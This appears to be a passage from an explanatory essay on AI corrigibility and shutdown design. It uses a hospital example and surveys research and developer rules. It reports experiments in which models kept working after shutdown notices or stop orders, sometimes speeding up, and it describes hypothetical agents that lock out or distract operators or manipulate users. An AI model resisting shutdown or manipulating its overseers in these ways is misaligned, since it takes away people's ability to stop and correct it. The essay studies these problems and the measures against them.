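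None of this depends on what Mara intends. If stopping at 14:10 would do more harm than good, she is vigilant whether or not she completes her reach. Carey and Everitt also avoid relying on the agent's intentions. The informal definition in *Corrigibility* requires that a system not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers. Shutdown instructability instead depends on behaviour and its consequences, which are easier to test.

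When the operator intends to stop the agent but can't, the conditions cover only the cases in which stopping it is necessary. If the agent locks Mara out on a bad afternoon, a necessary request never arrives, so the agent has failed to ensure vigilance. But if it locks her out on a good afternoon, when she mistakenly wants to stop it, it violates none of the conditions, because no request arrives for it to disobey and none was necessary.

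Vigilance and caution also depend on the person's values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an agent that knew those values completely would hardly need instructions. They suggest methods that might approximate vigilance and caution without this knowledge, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits for the operator, or training agents to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an assistant five goals in order of priority: deferring to the person, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing its task. In a simple game, the best policy for this assistant is always to wait for approval and to leave the switch as accessible as it would otherwise have been. However, the assistant measures interference against what would have happened if it had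 done nothing. If a colleague had already locked Mara out, the assistant would therefore incur no penalty for leaving the door locked.

### Time limits

The person in Nayebi's game always answers a request for approval with either "on" or "off". Mara might be on the phone and not answer, so a designer has to decide what the agent should do in that case. If the agent may work only until a time limit that somebody must keep renewing, it will stop at the limit when nobody answers.

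Suppose the agent can work for 15 minutes at a time and Mara last renewed the limit at 14:00. Her reach at 14:10 doesn't stop the agent, because it still has permission to run. At 14:15 it stops unless she renews the limit. This works even if the button is broken, the door is locked or she has fainted, as long as the clock runs on a separate system and the agent can't renew the limit itself. The time limit is the only outward trigger in the table that doesn't need the operator to act when she wants the agent to stop.

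The disadvantage is the delay. If Mara has no other way to stop the agent and could decide to do so at any moment, she will wait seven and a half minutes on average. A five-minute limit reduces this to two and a half, but she then has to renew it 96 times in an eight-hour shift instead of 32. If she has a 1 per cent chance of missing each renewal by accident, the chance of at least one needless stop is

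1 − 0.99³² = 0.28 with the 15-minute limit

1 − 0.99⁹⁶ = 0.62 with the five-minute limit

The limit may also expire at a bad moment, so the agent has to be safe to stop at any time.

Renewals raise the same questions about intention as presses do. Mara may click "renew" from habit or to give herself another minute to decide. She may also renew the limit at 14:00 and regret it at 14:03. The designer can count every click as permission, but a click made without thought is weak evidence that she wants the agent to continue. An agent that gains by running longer also has a reason to influence renewals, for example by reporting good news just before the limit expires. A time limit therefore works best alongside a button, because the button lets her stop the agent at once and the limit stops it when she can't reach the button.

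### What an informed operator would want

Requests and renewals both need somebody to supervise the agent, which may be impractical. Carey and Everitt also consider "shutdown aligned" agents, which stop whenever stopping would be better by the person's values, whether or not anyone asks. The definition uses only what the person can observe. A stronger version would use what the person would want if fully informed.

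At 14:07, a fully informed Mara would know about the wrong blood group and would probably want the agent to stop. At 14:10, she would know that the doubtful entry was only missing an accent. What she would want if fully informed can therefore be clear when her actual intention isn't, and she doesn't have to reach a button to express it.

But her informed wish can also conflict with her order. If she presses the button at 14:15 because of the accent, an agent that follows her informed wishes might carry on. Carey and Everitt's chatbot is an extreme example. It manipulates users into asking for the opposite of what suits them and then does the opposite of what they ask, so it stops for users who don't value the conversation and continues for those who do. The chatbot is shutdown aligned, although it manipulates and disobeys everyone. If the users simply wanted it to obey them, the same behaviour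 would be worth −1 to them, while shutting down would be worth 0.

This example shows why control is different from good results. Carey and Everitt test for control by considering what would happen if people changed their minds. A shutdown-aligned agent may then leave them worse off than shutting down would, but an agent that is obedient and ensures vigilance won't, provided that the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

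In practice, the two approaches may lead to similar behaviour. Carey and Everitt prove that a cautious, shutdown-aligned agent has to let the person give an informed instruction, and then follow it, if the agent controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down in every case and is uncertain enough about the person's values. Only an agent that is confident about what people want can do without their requests, and that confidence may be mistaken.

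An informed wish can be indeterminate too. Mara can't read every record in both databases, so somebody has to decide how much information is enough. Her informed wish may also depend on the order in which she learns things, as with the billionaire choosing a charity. Nobody can ask the informed Mara what she wants, because she is hypothetical.

### Agents with no preference for longer runs

A clear trigger doesn't stop an agent from trying to influence it. Soares and colleagues studied agents that try to make somebody press their shutdown button, or to prevent it, and Thornley extends their results to a wider class of agents. Agents that distinguish between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether somebody presses their button. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence whether somebody presses the button later.

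Thornley's own remedy is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The hospital agent might prefer moving 30 wards' records by 15:00 to moving 29 by then. But it would have no preference between any run that ends at 15:00 and any that ends at 14:15, so in practice it would choose between them at random. Even a large improvement to one run would not make the agent prefer it to a run of another length, so lacking a preference is different from valuing the runs equally.

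Suppose the agent can either leave the staff alone or spend some effort distracting them, which makes Mara less likely to stop it.

| | Wards moved if it stops at 14:15 | Wards moved if it stops at 15:00 | Chance that it stops at 14:15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the staff alone | 10 | 30 | 90 per cent |
| Distract them | 9 | 29 | 10 per cent |

An agent that maximises the average number of wards compares

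0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12 if it leaves the staff alone

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 29 = 27 if it distracts them

and distracts them. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each length of run. Distracting the staff loses a ward in both cases, so it leaves them alone. It acts as if nothing it did could change how long it runs.

The proposal assumes that every run has a definite length. In Thornley's version, a run ends when the agent receives a specific signal to shut itself down. Suppose that in one run Mara reaches for the button at 14:10, draws back and presses it at 14:15, and in another she simply presses it at 14:15. If the signal is the button press, the two runs are equally long, so the agent can prefer the one in which it moved more records. If the signal is Mara's intention, it may be indeterminate whether the first run ended at 14:10, and therefore whether the agent is allowed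 to prefer one run to the other. The proposal removes a reason to interfere with the shutdown signal, but somebody still has to define the signal.

The signal can also fail to arrive by accident. An agent might build a factory on top of its only off switch because that was the most convenient site. Thornley proposes providing several ways to stop the agent, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance. This would help if the hospital agent locked the button room, but not if Mara intended a shutdown and no switch was ever used.

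Ignoring the chance of shutdown has drawbacks. Suppose an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if nobody shuts it down first. Thornley's agent steals even if theft makes an early shutdown almost certain, because stealing earns it a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley accepts this but notes that people could then stop the agent and retrain it.

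Thorstad objects that such agents also give up useful time. In experiments he discusses, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to vary the length of their games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. But agents trained this way often choose a short game even when a longer one would let them collect far more coins. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends partly on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown.

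### How models interpret orders to stop

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

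Rates of shutdown resistance varied greatly with the wording of the instructions. When the models were told to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in none of the runs and o3 in 2 per cent, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when it was told to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

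In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. They used a stricter standard, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

| What the model learned | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7 per cent |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84 per cent |
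| Complying took priority over all other instructions | 100 per cent |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100 per cent |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown came only after the maths | 100 per cent |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were mostly trying to finish the maths and that it was unclear to them which instruction mattered more. Gemini's written reasoning suggests that it was also unclear whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This possibility came up in 33 per cent of its failures without an advance warning. With the warning, Gemini failed far less often, but the possibility came up in 89 per cent of the failures.

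Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. They tried clarified instructions from the earlier tests and found them less effective than their own, which suggests that designers can't tell how clear an order is by reading it. In the comments on their post, one reader argued that the original warning wasn't very ambiguous, because someone told to take a maths quiz but to let anyone who asks take their pen wouldn't hide the pen. Another argued that a model may recognise that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goal and still give more weight to explicit instructions. On that view, clearer wording overrides the model's reason for resisting shutdown but doesn't remove it.

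The tests can't settle how strong that reason would be for an agent with lasting goals of its own, but they do show why an explicit order may not be enough. A person who tells a model to finish a task and then tells it to stop has given two explicit orders. Unless a rule ranks them, the model has to infer which one the person now intends it to follow.

These models date from 2025. The October 2026 tests by Biyani and colleagues cover successors to several of them, but the rates aren't directly comparable because those tests used software tasks instead of maths problems. On one set of command-line tasks, the researchers sent stop requests both with and without a way to verify the sender.

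| Model | Did not comply, with a signature check | Did not comply, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7 per cent | 47.5 per cent |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9 per cent | 29.1 per cent |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 per cent | 23.0 per cent |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4 per cent | 7.3 per cent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5 per cent | 6.7 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3 per cent | 3.7 per cent |

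Most models complied much more often when they could check who sent an order. The version with signatures also named a trusted operator and reminded the models that they could verify the request, so the check may not explain the whole improvement. Across these tasks and a second set of software tasks, the model carried on with the task without stopping, postponing or refusing in 77 per cent of the non-compliant responses where it had no way to check the sender.

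Wording also affected compliance in recorded sessions with real developers. An order beginning "Stop now, please" had the highest rate of non-compliance, at 2.7 per cent overall and 18.2 per cent for Qwen. The lowest rate, 0.3 per cent, followed a notice that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes, even though the notice didn't tell the model to stop. The notice may have worked better than the order because it removed the reason to finish the task.

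Some models took an order to stop as a reason to work faster. One message warned that the model had used 95 per cent of its budget for text and told it to terminate immediately. Without a signature check, models did not comply with this message in 31.1 per cent of the command-line tests. In one case Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Models' replies can also be unclear. In the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone in 18.5 per cent of the replies that Biyani and colleagues classed as non-compliant.

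These tests begin when the shutdown request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would appear fully compliant, as Biyani and colleagues point out. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the tests measure obedience but not vigilance. Low rates of non-compliance therefore don't show that an operator would know when to stop the agent.

### Developers' rules for their models

Developers have to tell their models how to handle orders that conflict or are unclear. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company's models should follow a chain of command, which includes the Model Spec (its published rules for models) and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The models should follow it "even when some people might disagree with the result", and should not pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own.

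This approach gives more weight to what people with authority have said than to a model's theory of what would be best for them. It can settle a conflict between a user who wants an agent to continue and a developer who has told it to stop. But ranking people doesn't resolve a conflict between two orders from the same person. If Mara says "finish the ward" and then "stop", the agent needs another rule, for instance that her later order replaces the earlier one. That rule still leaves some doubt if she says "stop after this ward" and then "all right, carry on".

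Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, partly so that its model Claude can find the best action in situations the rules didn't anticipate. Anthropic said when announcing the constitution that some firm rules remain for cases with especially high stakes. If Claude's aims conflict, it should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Claude can therefore judge what an unclear remark means, but it has a strong reason not to override a clear order on the grounds that a better-informed operator would want something else.

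At 14:10 Mara has given no order, so an agent following a chain of command would have no new instruction to rank and would presumably carry on with its task. An agent that used judgement might notice her hand, pause at the end of the record and ask whether she wanted it to continue. That would probably suit Mara better, but the staff would find it harder to predict.
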